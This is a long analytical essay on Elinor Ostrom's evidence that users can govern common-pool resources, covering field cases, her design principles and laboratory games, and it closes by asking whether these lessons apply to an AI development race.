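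Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Cambridge, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous in itself. Even if nobody is racing yet, such talk can encourage developers to cut corners, make cooperation harder and help to start a real race. In terms of the table, it makes developers expect a larger prize and trust their rivals less, and either change can be enough to make them race.

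Wars and arms races offer some support for this. Albert Einstein had urged the United States to look into atomic weapons, but Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him as saying in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one. American officials made the same kind of mistake in the missile race, but they were responding to Soviet boasts and their own intelligence estimates, so more careful public language might not have changed much.

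The warning matters most in an assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma in the first column of the table, describing the situation differently would not make restraint the better choice, but better evidence about the danger or an agreement to share the gains might.

Many of the models assume a race from the start. The teams in Armstrong's model can choose how careful to be, but they can't talk to one another, decline to build the AI, or agree on a rule and punish whoever breaks it. The 60 per cent chance of disaster for five teams applies to teams that can do none of these things.

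## Ostrom's field evidence that users can govern a commons

Many farmers and fishers who share real resources can make and enforce rules, unlike the teams in Armstrong's model. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom asked why some groups govern a common-pool resource for centuries while others ruin it.

Ostrom, who later shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, argued against two groups of writers who each believed they had the only solution. William Ophuls wrote in 1973 that people could avoid the tragedy of the commons only through "the tragic necessity of Leviathan", meaning a government with strong coercive powers. Robert J. Smith wrote in 1981 that private property was the only way. Ostrom already knew of water users near Los Angeles who fitted neither description.

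Ostrom had studied groundwater users for her doctorate in the 1960s. When a colleague asked in 1981 how she knew that their arrangements still worked, she had no good answer. Her student William Blomquist checked and found that they did. Groundwater alone couldn't support a general theory, so Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University began collecting other people's case studies. They eventually listed nearly 5,000, most of which cited only work from their own discipline or region. The team picked out studies based on long fieldwork that described the resource, its users, their rules and the results. Ostrom looked for what the longest-lasting institutions had in common, then compared them with newer ones and with failures.

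### When the enforcer makes mistakes

Before turning to the cases, Ostrom used a simple game to show that state control can leave users worse off. Two herders get 10 each if both limit their herds and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder gets 11 and the other loses 1. A fine of 2 for overgrazing solves this prisoner's dilemma if the official imposing it is never wrong.

If the official judges each herder correctly only 70 per cent of the time, three in ten overgrazers escape the penalty, and three in ten herders who kept to the limit have to pay it.

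| One herder's average payoff | No fine | Fine of 2, always correct | Fine of 2, correct 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It overgrazes, the other holds back | 11 | 9 | 9.6 |
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 | 9.4 |
| Both overgraze | 0 | −2 | −1.4 |
| It holds back, the other overgrazes | −1 | −1 | −1.6 |

In the last column, overgrazing is again the better choice whatever the other herder does. Both herders overgraze and get −1.4 each, which is less than they would get with no official.

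Without fines, overgrazing always brings a herder 1 more than holding back. If the fine is 2 and the official is right with probability *p*, an overgrazer pays 2*p* on average and an obedient herder pays 2(1 − *p*). The fine works only if the overgrazer pays over 1 more than the obedient herder, so *p* has to be above 75 per cent. A fine of 5 would lower that threshold to 60 per cent, but with an official who is right 60 per cent of the time, an obedient herder would lose 2 on average to mistaken fines. If the official is right no more than half the time, no fine will work.

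Ostrom's alternative was for the herders to write their own contract and pay somebody to enforce it. Both gain if each one's share of the cost is less than 10, and either can refuse a bad contract. The comparison is a little unfair, because she assumed that the hired enforcer never makes mistakes. But herders who use the same meadow every year know roughly how much grazing it can bear, and they can see what their neighbours do. Only evidence can show whether they will use that knowledge to police one another.

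### Törbel's pastures and forests

Törbel is a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people. The anthropologist Robert Netting studied there in 1970 and 1971, according to Global Geneva's *Törbel*. He found that the villagers owned their gardens and grainfields privately but held the summer pastures and forests in common. Legal documents about land there go back to 1224. In 1483 the residents formed an association to regulate the commons, and a foreigner who bought land in Törbel gained no right to use the commons.

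A rule of 1517, which Netting reported was still in force, forbade citizens to send more cows up the mountain than they could feed through the winter. A local official could fine anyone who did and keep half the fine. The rule was also easy to enforce, because the villagers counted each family's cows as soon as the herd went up, to work out the family's share of the summer's cheese. A family that hid a cow would have lost the cheese due for it.

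The villagers handled timber just as carefully. A forester marked the trees ready to cut. Teams from the eligible households felled them and piled the logs into roughly equal stacks, and a lottery decided which household got which stack. Because the teams didn't know who would get each stack, they couldn't gain by making one bigger.

These villagers had owned private land for centuries, so they knew the alternative when they kept the commons. Netting thought common ownership suited land that has a low, unreliable yield per acre and is useful only in large pieces. Ostrom made a similar point about dividing a meadow between two owners. If rain falls on one half this year and the other half next year, each owner will sometimes have too little grass for a herd that the whole meadow could have fed.

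Late marriage and emigration helped the rules work by limiting the number of people who depended on the land. Ostrom couldn't learn from Törbel how people first agree on such rules, because nobody recorded the arguments.

### Los Angeles and San Bernardino

The case of the groundwater basins beneath Los Angeles was recent enough that Ostrom could attend the users' meetings. The basins are layers of sand and gravel that rain refills with water. If users pump out more water than rain replaces, the layers can compact and hold less, and seawater can enter basins near the coast.

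California law encouraged a race to pump. Someone who openly took water that others had a claim to could gain a superior right to it after five years, but nobody knew whether a basin had water to spare. Lawyers therefore advised clients to pump what they needed and defend their pumping in court later.

In the Raymond Basin, the city of Pasadena pumped as much groundwater as everyone else combined. It tried to negotiate voluntary cuts, failed, and in 1937 sued the city of Alhambra and 30 other users. In 1943 a referee reported to the court that the pumpers were taking about 30,000 acre-feet a year, though they could safely take only about 22,000. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) If they couldn't agree on who would give up the difference, a judge would decide, and nobody could predict how.

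In Ostrom's simplified version, landowners above the basin used 12,000 acre-feet and other users, mainly water companies, took 18,000. The landowners would keep only 4,000 if the judge favoured the companies, and the companies would keep only 10,000 if the judge favoured the landowners. Cutting everyone by the same percentage would leave the landowners with 8,800 and the companies with 13,200, well above what each would keep if they lost in court. Within six months, all but two of the 32 parties had signed an agreement to cut their use by the same percentage.

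| Basin | Number of users | Lawsuit began | First agreement | Final judgment | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond | 32 parties | 1937 | 1943 | 1944 | $300,000 |
| West | About 500 parties | 1945 | 1954 | 1961 | $3 million |
| Central | About 750 well owners | 1962 | 1962 | 1965 | $450,000 |

Agreement was harder to reach in the West Basin. By 1952 its users were pumping 90,000 acre-feet a year, three times what the referee considered safe, and even supporters of a joint reduction wouldn't accept a cut of two thirds. The users settled on a return to 1949 levels, a cut of a little under 30 per cent. The agreement would take effect only when the holders of 80 per cent of the rights had signed, a threshold much like Schelling's *k*, so nobody risked cutting back alone.

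One city, Hawthorne, refused to sign and pumped more than before. It saved at least $100,000 while its neighbours paid for imported water, until the final judgment bound it too.

Central Basin's users had watched all this. They hired engineers to collect the facts before anyone sued, and they reached their first agreement within ten months of going to court.

Each year afterwards, a court-appointed official called a watermaster published how much each party had pumped. When the Moneta Water Company took more than its share, the watermaster described the company's behaviour over several pages of an annual report, and the company soon began to comply. By the time Ostrom wrote, the three agreements had run for a combined 107 years with very few violations.

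In neighbouring San Bernardino County, a similar plan failed. Voters created the Mojave Water Agency in 1960, and in 1966 it went to court to settle water rights for the whole region. The agency treated the region as a single basin, though it contained 15, some of them unconnected. It negotiated mainly with the largest pumpers, while small users had no association in which to discuss the plan. After political fights and several recall elections, the lawsuit stopped in 1974. Nobody had limited pumping by the time Ostrom published her book.

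Martin Sustrik, in *Inadequate Equilibria vs. Governance of the Commons*, thinks the real cause was that officials imposed the West Basin model. That probably contributed, but the users also had less reason to believe they shared a problem. In a 1964 report, the state denied that two of the region's large sub-basins were losing water.

### Failure and repair in Sri Lanka

Rice farmers have good reason to take more water than they need, because too little damages the crop, while too much does hardly any harm and saves a lot of weeding. Farmers near the head of a canal can therefore flood their fields while those at the far end get too little.

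At Kirindi Oya, an irrigation system of about 2,500 acres, the village official who enforced the water rules originally received a share of the crop, so he gained if the water reached everyone. A 1958 reform replaced him with an elected secretary, who got a fixed sum per acre whether or not anybody farmed it. Several secretaries admitted that they did nothing about water theft, though they regularly took farmers to court for not paying the acreage charge. By the mid-1970s the authorities had received about 200 reports of water theft and officially pursued none. One illegal channel had been taking water from the main canal for about fifteen years.

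Large landowners captured some of the committees and politicians protected their supporters, so elections didn't give the farmers control of their water. A farmer who kept to a fair share would only have left more for the others to steal.

The much larger Gal Oya system was in a similar state in the late 1970s. Most farmers upstream were Sinhalese and most at the far end were Tamil, and they trusted neither each other nor the irrigation officials. The original repair plan called for stricter discipline. A Sri Lankan research institute and a team from Cornell University instead sent in organisers, graduates with farming backgrounds who were willing to live in the area.

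The organisers started by visiting farmers and asking about their problems. They then got the dozen or so farmers who shared a field channel to do a small job together, such as mending a gate. Each group chose a representative by consensus only after it had done this. The representatives met at higher levels, up to a committee that discussed policy with officials.

In January 1983, fifteen Tamil and twelve Sinhalese farmers spent three days clearing a channel that had not carried water to its far end for about twenty years. This brought another 1,000 acres into cultivation. In a later survey, 80 per cent of farmers said channel clearing had been poor before the groups existed, and 6 per cent said it was still poor in 1986.

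The project had its own failures. Nearly all the organisers left for permanent jobs, and the farmers, who were expected to work without pay, finished only 30 to 60 per cent of the field channels. The project also repaired the physical works, so the new groups were not solely responsible for the extra water.

### The eight design principles

The institutions that lasted had different rules. Even four irrigation systems close together in eastern Spain divide their water differently. Ostrom looked instead for more general features and found seven in all the lasting cases, plus an eighth in the larger ones. She called them design principles and described the list as still speculative.

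| Principle | Why it helps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Members won't hold back if outsiders can take what they leave | Buying land in Törbel gave a newcomer no right to the commons |
| Rules that fit local conditions and match duties to benefits | A rule that works in one place may waste water or seem unfair in another | Alicante, which has a dam, auctions water by the hour because users know how much there is |
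| Users can help change the rules | They know the resource and can correct a bad rule | Fishers at Alanya in Turkey spent over ten years improving a system for sharing fishing sites |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Users can dismiss a lazy guard | In some Japanese villages, all eligible men took turns patrolling the common land |
| Graduated sanctions | Mild penalties keep occasional offenders willing to comply, and harsher ones stop persistent offenders | Japanese penalties ran from a gift of sake to banishment |
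| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Every rule is open to interpretation, and people make honest mistakes | Valencia's water court meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral, without lawyers |
| The state respects users' right to organise | Otherwise anyone who dislikes a rule can get officials to override it | At Mawelle in Sri Lanka, police made fishers admit 24 extra nets to an overcrowded beach |
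| Several layers of organisation, in larger systems | A field channel and a main canal have different problems | Nine Philippine irrigation groups belong to a federation that maintains their shared works |

The principles depend on one another. A guard who finds a stranger grazing cattle can do little if nobody has decided who may use the pasture. Users who write their own rules can choose ones that are easy to monitor, as Törbel's villagers did with the cows.

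### Why mild penalties can be enough

In the long-lasting commons Ostrom studied, fines were rarely more than a small fraction of what a user could gain by cheating, too little to deter anyone in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A Spanish farmer who stole water in a dry season might save an entire crop and risk only a minor penalty, yet most farmers obeyed the rules.

Ostrom's explanation uses Margaret Levi's idea of "quasi-voluntary compliance". Levi had written about taxpayers, who will usually pay if they believe that others are paying too and that the state will coerce those who don't. Ostrom's users commit to following the rules, except in an emergency, as long as most others do. Their position is close to an assurance game, so they mainly need good evidence that the others are complying.

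Monitoring assures users of a commons that others are following the rules. Ostrom pointed out that it also benefits the watcher, because a farmer who checks on the neighbours and finds nobody cheating knows that it is safe to go on complying. Theorists had assumed that hardly anyone would monitor, since the watcher does the work and everybody shares the benefit. Under some rules, monitoring also takes almost no effort. When farmers take turns using a canal, the next in line is already waiting at the gate and will notice if the one before runs over time.

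A small fine reassures even the person who pays it, because it shows that the guards are likely to catch other people too. A large fine on someone who broke a rule once, under pressure, might only cause resentment. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka took wood illegally from the common forest. The guards kept quiet because they thought the hardship was temporary and the forest would survive.

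Such tolerance makes sense only when a single violation does limited damage. In Shiwa, another Japanese village, one broken dike during a drought could have ruined many farmers. Nobody trusted even the official guards to resist temptation, so all the adult men, guards included, patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency was over.

Cheats also risked losing more than the fine. People who expect to spend their lives in one village care about their reputations, and a Japanese village could ostracise a persistent offender. The cases therefore don't show that people will obey the rules when every kind of penalty is mild.

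A small fine can also backfire. Sustrik mentions a study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which parents became more likely to collect their children late from day care after the centre began fining them for it, because the fine made lateness seem acceptable. Penalties that rise with each offence partly guard against this, because repeat offenders can't keep paying the original fine. Researchers can't easily separate the effect of fines from that of monitoring or communication in field cases, so some, including Ostrom, also ran laboratory experiments.

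### Later tests and their limits

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, analysed 91 studies that had evaluated Ostrom's principles and found that the evidence supported them well. Resilience Alliance's *Revisiting Ostrom's Design principles for community-based Natural Resource Management* notes that the 2010 review also divided three of the principles in two, separating conditions that Ostrom had combined. A village may know exactly who can use a fishery without knowing where the fishery ends. A harvesting rule may suit the resource but share the work unfairly, and guards may watch the fishers closely without checking how many fish are left.

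A principle might also work only in combination with others. Baggio, Barnett and Perez-Ibara (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, examined 69 cases from irrigation, fishing and forestry to see which principles occurred together and which combinations led to social and ecological success. Asking which combinations work is better than asking whether each principle helps on its own, but it takes a lot of evidence to answer. Eight principles, each present or absent, make 256 combinations, so 69 cases can cover at most about a quarter of them.

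Ostrom chose her main cases because they had lasted. This was a sensible way to learn what lasting institutions look like, but some commons that collapsed may have followed the same principles. She acknowledged that the cases showed that self-government was feasible, not that it was likely. A decade later, Ostrom (2000) still reported in *Reformulating the Commons* that many communities had succeeded over long periods while others had failed to prevent overuse.

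An institution for governing a commons can also last without being efficient. The Philippine federation could have grown more rice by sending more water to the groups at the lower end. Its members preferred to divide the water roughly in proportion to the labour and materials each group contributed, and none complained that this was unfair when a researcher asked about their main irrigation problems.

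The principles may not explain why the institutions survived. The lasting cases also had stable populations with similar interests, who expected their grandchildren to farm the same land. Such people may find it easier both to write good rules and to cooperate without them. Gal Oya is the best evidence against this explanation, because its farmers were initially divided and distrustful, and their behaviour changed within a few years of the organisers' arrival. But it is one project, and it began with outside money.

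Ostrom's groups also worked within a single country, and most were small. The largest and best-documented success, in Los Angeles, relied heavily on the state. A state agency measured how much water the Raymond and West Basins could supply, the legislature let users create a new district that could tax pumping, and the prospect of a judge's decision led the parties to negotiate. The city of Hawthorne stayed out of the West Basin agreement for seven years and gave in only after a court ordered it to.

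## Laboratory evidence on talk, monitoring and punishment

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested how talk and punishment, first separately and then together, affected groups that shared an artificial common-pool resource in a laboratory. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes's statement in *Leviathan* that covenants without the sword are only words.

### Eight players and a pool

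In each round, eight players receive 10 tokens each (25 in some sessions) and divide them between a safe investment, which pays 5 cents per token, and a shared pool. If the group puts *X* tokens into the pool, the pool pays 23*X* − 0.25*X*² cents in total, and the players split this in proportion to what they put in. Each token in the pool therefore pays 23 − 0.25*X* cents, so every extra token lowers the return on all the others. Once the pool holds 72 tokens, it pays no better than the safe investment.

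The group gains 18*X* − 0.25*X*² cents more than it would by leaving everything in the safe investment. One more token adds about 18 − 0.5*X* cents, an amount that falls to zero when *X* is 36, so the group can gain at most 324 cents a round.

A selfish player counts only their own share of the damage. If the other seven put in *Y* tokens in total and this player puts in *x*, the player gains *x*(18 − 0.25(*Y* + *x*)), which is highest when *x* is 36 − *Y*/2. If all eight reason this way, *Y* is 7*x*, so *x* = 36 − 3.5*x*, which gives 8 tokens each and 64 in all. The group then gains 128 cents, or 39.5 per cent of the most it could have gained. The game has the same structure as Gordon's fishery, but with eight owners instead of the two or five in the earlier example.

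Players who couldn't communicate did roughly as badly as the theory predicts, or worse. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, reports that groups with 10 tokens each got 34 per cent of the possible gain and groups with 25 tokens each got 21 per cent. But hardly anyone settled on the predicted 8 tokens. Players said afterwards that they put more into the pool when it had just paid over 5 cents a token and less when it hadn't, so the total kept rising and falling.

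The next table gives Ostrom's figures for the 25-token game. The last column is the share of decisions in which a player broke the group's agreement.

| What the players could do | Gain before the cost of punishing (%) | Gain after that cost (%) | Agreements broken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | 21 | 21 | – |
| Talk once | 55 | 55 | 25 |
| Talk before every round | 73 | 73 | 13 |
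| Punish, under a system the researchers imposed | 37 | 9 | – |
| Talk once, then punish under the imposed system | 85 | 67 | – |
| Talk, then adopt their own system of punishment | 93 | 90 | 4 |

*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, an earlier review (Ostrom 1999), gives some different averages. Groups that could neither talk nor punish averaged −3 per cent, meaning they would have earned more by ignoring the pool, and groups that talked before every round averaged 62 per cent. The effects run in the same direction in both sources.

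### Why talk should not matter

After talking face to face, the players went back to their terminals and chose in private. The researchers didn't enforce any promises, and everyone learned only the group's total. Game theorists call such unenforced communication cheap talk. It can help in an assurance game, but in the pool game a selfish player who believes the others' promises should put in more. Playing many rounds shouldn't help either if everyone knows that the game will end. Nobody has a selfish reason to keep a promise in the last round, so nobody can gain by protecting trust in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

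Groups with 10 tokens each got 99 per cent of the possible gain when they could talk before every round, and players exceeded the agreed amount in only 19 of 368 decisions. In another version, players had to contribute to the cost of a meeting before they could talk, which is itself a collective action problem. These groups still averaged about 80 per cent of the possible gain.

Talk worked less well with 25 tokens, which Ostrom compares to giving woodcutters chainsaws instead of handsaws. Suppose seven players have put in 32 tokens between them, and the eighth has promised to put in 4, which would gain that player 36 cents. With 10 tokens, the eighth player can put in all 10 and gain 75 cents, at a cost to the other seven of 48 cents. With 25 tokens, the most profitable breach is to put in 20. It gains the player 100 cents and costs the others 128. (The researchers halved the earnings in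 the 25-token game to keep the payments similar, so the cheat's extra cash was actually a little less than in the 10-token game. The damage was still greater.)

Janssen, Lee and Tyson list five possible reasons why talk works: people come to feel part of a group, understand the game better, learn who is likely to cooperate, commit themselves to one another, and create or strengthen norms. Better understanding can't be the whole explanation. Ostrom describes an experiment in which Moir simply told the players which joint strategy would earn the most. They cut back in the next round and then carried on as before.

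Agreements and scolding seem to have done more. Players were indignant when the total was too high, and a remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to get the unknown offender to comply again. That would make little sense if the players cared only about money. If many of them preferred to keep a promise as long as the others did, they were in much the same position as Levi's taxpayers. This is an inference from how people behaved, though. Marco Janssen, who has run many such experiments, writes in a blog post, *Science paper*, that he is unsure of the precise reason.

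### Punishment with and without an agreement

In the punishment sessions, a display showed what each player, identified only by a number, had put in. After each round, a player could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. Selfish players would never do this in a game with a known end, because the punisher pays the fee while the whole group shares any benefit. The actual players punished often, and more so when the fee was low.

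Players mostly fined people who had put a lot into the pool, and the group's gain rose from 21 to 37 per cent. But fees and fines used up three quarters of the total gain, leaving the groups with less than if nobody had been able to punish. Some of the fines were what Ostrom calls "blind revenge". Players who had been fined didn't know who had fined them, so they fined people who had put in little, guessing that they were responsible.

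A single discussion beforehand greatly changed the result. Groups that talked once and could then punish kept 67 per cent of the possible gain after subtracting the cost of punishment, compared with 55 per cent for groups that talked once but couldn't punish.

The researchers also called back six groups of experienced players and let them decide whether to have fines, how large the fines should be, and how much each player should put into the pool. Four groups adopted fines, ranging from 10 cents to a dollar. They kept 90 per cent of the gain and spent very little on punishing, because players rarely broke the agreement. The two groups that didn't adopt fines got 56 per cent, and their members put in more than they should have 42 per cent of the time.

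This result gives the strongest support to Ostrom's field evidence, where users obeyed rules they had helped to write. It is also the least well supported, since it rests on six groups. Four of them chose to adopt fines, and people who can agree on a system of fines might have cooperated well without one. An experiment that assigned the same fines to some groups and let others vote on them would better show whether the fines raised cooperation or more cooperative groups chose them.

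### A resource that grows back

The pool in these experiments is the same every round, however much the players took before. *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment with a resource that people could exhaust. Five players moved figures around a computer grid and collected tokens worth 2 cents each. The grid started with 210 tokens, and new ones grew at a rate that depended on how many were left. A group that quickly took every token would collect little more than the original 210 in a four-minute period, while one that kept about half the grid full until near the end could collect around 665.

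Thirty-three groups each played six periods. In three of them, the players could send text messages beforehand, punish one another, or do both; in the other three they could do neither. Punishing cost a player one token and took two from the target.

Groups that began without being able to talk or punish each other emptied the grid of tokens in about 90 seconds, and did it faster in the second and third periods than in the first. Being able to talk raised a group's harvest by about 92 tokens a period, from a base of roughly 300. A common plan was to wait for a set time while the tokens multiplied. Groups that had talked in the first three periods kept doing well after the researchers turned off messaging.

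Punishment by itself had no measurable effect on the harvest. Janssen and colleagues think players couldn't tell whether a fine was for collecting too many tokens, moving too fast or working in the wrong corner of the grid. Players fined without any discussion behaved no differently afterwards, whereas those who could talk slowed down. Once groups could no longer talk or punish, cooperation was less likely to last among those that had done both than among those that had only talked.

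When players could not talk, they retaliated after 13 per cent of punishments, and fear of retaliation was an important reason they gave for not punishing. When they could talk, they retaliated after 9 per cent, and nobody gave that reason.

Some players also punish those who cooperate, as Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported in *Science* in 2008. Janssen and colleagues list this study among several experiments in which punishing cost more than the extra cooperation was worth. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) argue that such results come partly from how researchers set up the game. Laboratory players usually punish alone and on impulse, but in the small societies that anthropologists study, people gossip first and act only if most of the group thinks the punishment is justified. In Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's mathematical model, people signal that they are willing to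 punish, and do so only if enough others are willing too. Punishment then raises the group's average payoff, because punishing a free rider costs less in total when more people take part.

### Inspectors, stakes and outsiders

A rule can also make revenge unprofitable. Ostrom (2005) describes an experiment by Marco Casari and Charles Plott based on the charters that villages in the Italian Alps used for centuries. Players could pay a fee to inspect anyone else's decision. If that person had taken more than the permitted amount, the inspector collected a fine for each extra unit, much as the official in Törbel kept half the fine for an extra cow. An inspector who chose someone who had obeyed the limit lost the fee. With large fines, the groups reached 94 per cent of the possible gain, or 77 per cent after subtracting the cost of inspections. Players who took little from the resource were the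 most eager to inspect others.

This experiment also used stakes more than three times as high as the original ones. In the original 25-token game, selfish play and the best joint strategy differed by only about 12 cents a round per player, so people may have kept their promises because doing so cost them little. With the higher stakes and no inspection, players still overused the pool, getting 28 per cent of the gain.

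Juan-Camilo Cardenas's work in rural Colombia is better evidence against that suspicion. The players were villagers who gathered wood from forests, and they could earn nearly two days' wages in a few hours. Talking raised their earnings from 58 to 76 per cent of the maximum, though it helped less in groups with large differences in wealth. Other villagers could not talk but were given a rule limiting each of them to the amount that was best for the group, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. They earned less than the villagers who had only talked. Even so, two days' wages is far less than a frontier developer might expect to gain from getting ahead.

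The original players also had equal numbers of tokens. When Hackett, Schlager and Walker gave half of each group 24 tokens and the other half 8, talk still brought the groups close to the best total, even though the players had an obvious reason to argue over who should cut back. Excluding some players from the discussion made much more difference. Schmitt, Swope and Walker let six of the eight players talk and kept the other two apart. The next table compares their results with those of the original groups.

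| Who could talk | Agreement rate (%) | Agreements broken (%) | Share of possible gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 95 | 13 | 73 |
| Six, with the two outsiders limited to 4–12 tokens each | 98 | 16 | 80 |
| Six, with no special limit on the outsiders | 31 | 50 | 6 |

The payoffs explain part of this collapse. If all eight play selfishly, each gains 16 cents. If the six hold back and the outsiders respond in whatever way earns them the most, the six do best by putting in 6 tokens each. Each of the six then gains 18 cents, while each outsider puts in 12 tokens and gains 36 cents. An agreement that earns each of the six only 2 cents more than selfish play is hardly worth the trouble. If the outsiders can't put in more than 12 tokens, however, the six can safely cut to 4 each and gain 24 cents each.

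Suspicion also made cooperation harder, because the six saw only the total. When it was too high, they couldn't tell whether an outsider or one of their own had caused it, and a member who cheated could always blame the outsiders. Only three groups played each of these two versions, and the groups whose outsiders could take only a limited amount were already doing better before anybody talked. But the result fits Schelling's point that a coalition's prospects depend on how much outsiders can take.

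No player in any of these experiments could win outright and end the game. A player who broke a promise by putting in 20 tokens instead of 4 gained an extra 32 cents. If the others then went back to selfish play, that player would lose 10 cents in every later round, so the breach would lose money overall if four or more rounds remained. A developer or a state that expected to gain a permanent lead by breaking an agreement would have no such later losses to consider. The experiments also left out irreversible harm. Even the groups that stripped Janssen's grid in 90 seconds started the next period with a new one.

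## Why AI risk writing passed over this evidence, and whether its reasons hold

Alexander doesn't mention Ostrom in his 2014 essay on Moloch, although he published it 24 years after *Governing the Commons* came out and five years after she shared a Nobel prize for research on how people get out of such traps. He draws mainly on Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky, and argues at length with several "neoreactionary" bloggers, who wanted to replace democracy with something closer to monarchy. Other influential writers on AI risk wrote a lot about cooperation, but they too made little use of evidence about how people achieve it.

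### What AI risk writers cited

The 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues has seven references. Six are about AI, and the other is about knowledge that is dangerous to share. They recommended building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. They also said teams could consider agreements to move away from the Nash equilibrium when the danger was especially great. But they didn't discuss how rival teams would reach such an agreement or what would make them keep it, questions Ostrom had spent her career studying.

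Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* discusses protecting "global commons" and "the very worst kinds of tragedy of the commons", but it does not cite Hardin, Ostrom or Mancur Olson. The Olson in its references is a different author, who wrote about the Aum Shinrikyo cult. It does cite Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*.

Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* is mostly about a different problem. *Announcing "Inadequate Equilibria"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, lists chapters on why societies neglect easy improvements and how to allow for this when making decisions. One of the book's examples is the poor treatment of babies with short bowel syndrome. As Sustrik reads it, parents can't fix the medical system but may be able to get a better medicine from abroad for their own child.

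Bostrom gave more thought to joint action in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's notes on his discussion of collaboration, he thought collaboration should begin early, while nobody knew who would gain most from it, though few people would see its importance then. He suggested starting with the promotion of a "common good principle", under which developers would build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

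Ostrom's cases include groups that benefited from this kind of ignorance. The people of Törbel divided their timber into equal stacks because a lottery would decide who got which stack, and the Raymond Basin's water users settled partly because none of them could predict whom a judge would favour. But those groups agreed on a specific division of wood or water. AI developers could all endorse the common good principle and still disagree about how much testing is enough or who should check it.

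### Sustrik's exception

Martin Sustrik compared Ostrom's evidence with Yudkowsky's book and Alexander's essay in a 2018 post, *Inadequate Equilibria vs. Governance of the Commons*. In an earlier review, he had complained that Yudkowsky explained bad equilibria very well but proposed no way to change them. He had sketched a few ideas of his own, and now wanted something backed by evidence.

Sustrik liked that Ostrom could put a price on a solution. Spread over 50 years, as the cost of a dam would be, the West Basin lawsuit cost water users $2.50 a year for each acre-foot of water rights. He joked that readers of Alexander's essay would think they had to sacrifice a black goat and hire an exorcist to solve a coordination problem, while Ostrom's book made it look more like hiring a couple of lawyers and an accountant.

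He also picked out rules that work without punishment. One Philippine irrigation association pays its officials with plots at the far end of the canal, where water arrives last, so they have a personal reason to get it there. In three Japanese villages, rights to the commons belonged to households, so a large family got no more wood or grass than a small one. The villages' population barely grew between 1721 and 1846. Hardin assumed that parents could pass much of the burden of extra children on to everybody else. The household rule removed part of this incentive to have more children, although other causes may also have kept families small.

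One LessWrong reader nominated the post for the forum's review of posts from 2018 and asked to hear from someone else who had read Ostrom's book. Another pointed out that all the examples were fairly small. This reader wrote that paying officials in land at the end of a canal may solve a water problem, but asked what the equivalent would be in an arms race between nations.

Sustrik's conclusion was more hopeful than Ostrom's. He saw no reason why shared resources should be easier to manage than other bad equilibria, and suggested that people might be able to escape any of them by trying again whenever they failed. That is reasonable advice for water users, who can negotiate again after a lawsuit collapses, but it is much less reassuring if the failure is a catastrophe.

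### Where the silence came from

Alexander's interest in traps came partly from an argument about libertarianism. He took the fish-farm example from an earlier essay against libertarianism, and wrote that it felt like the core of his objection. In the Moloch essay, he described politics as a trade-off between "discoordination and tyranny", with libertarians on one side and monarchists on the other. People debating whether society needs a ruler can easily overlook a village that fines its own members. Hardin missed the same possibility when he considered only socialism and private enterprise.

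That is documented in his writing, but its effect on his reading is an inference. He knew that people cooperate without a king, because he listed guilds, traditions and friendships among the things that keep people out of traps. He discounted such institutions because their members compete with one another for jobs and status. As several readers replied, the same is true of a royal court, where the monarch needs the loyalty of generals and officials and so can't ignore their interests.

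His other main tools were game theory and natural selection. The hosts of the podcast Very Bad Wizards asked whether his "rationalist conception of human nature" ignored Joe Henrich, who studies how cultures evolve, and Robert Frank, an economist who has written about emotions and cooperation. So he may have passed over other researchers on human behaviour besides Ostrom. But his reliance on game theory can't fully explain why he left her out, since she used it too.

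Her results may also have been hard to put into a model. Armstrong and colleagues needed numbers for capability and enmity, but "graduated sanctions" is a qualitative description. A commenter on Sustrik's post described her method as giving many examples and then generalising fairly lightly from them. This explanation is also an inference, and it doesn't fit her laboratory work, which measured how much groups gained from talking and from fining one another.

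A belief in central control probably mattered more. Bostrom wrote that with effective global governance, the solution to a dangerous contest between states "becomes trivial", because the governing authority can prohibit all of them from using the technology destructively. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to study how farmers share a canal. But making global governance effective is most of the difficulty. Ostrom's game with two herders showed that an official who makes too many mistakes can leave people worse off than having no official. A global authority would have to detect violations, punish the right party and resist capture by one of the rivals, and Ostrom's research is largely about how institutions manage to do this.

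AI risk writers may also simply not have known about this evidence. Even specialists on the commons seem to have read little of one another's work, since most of the case studies that Ostrom's team collected cited only work from their own discipline or region. It is not very surprising that people writing about superintelligence didn't read it either.

None of this settles whether Ostrom's evidence applies to an AI race. There are good reasons to doubt that it does, though some are stronger than others.

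### Whether anything runs out

AI developers share some things that each of them can use up, so an AI race may be partly a commons. The comparison doesn't seem to extend to the models themselves, because one company's model doesn't use up another's, whereas grass and groundwater run out if people take too much.

One is the margin of safety. Suppose each careless release has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Ten releases then carry a total risk of about 18 per cent. If the public would accept a total risk of 5 per cent, two releases would use up most of it, whichever companies made them, and a third release would push the total above 5 per cent.

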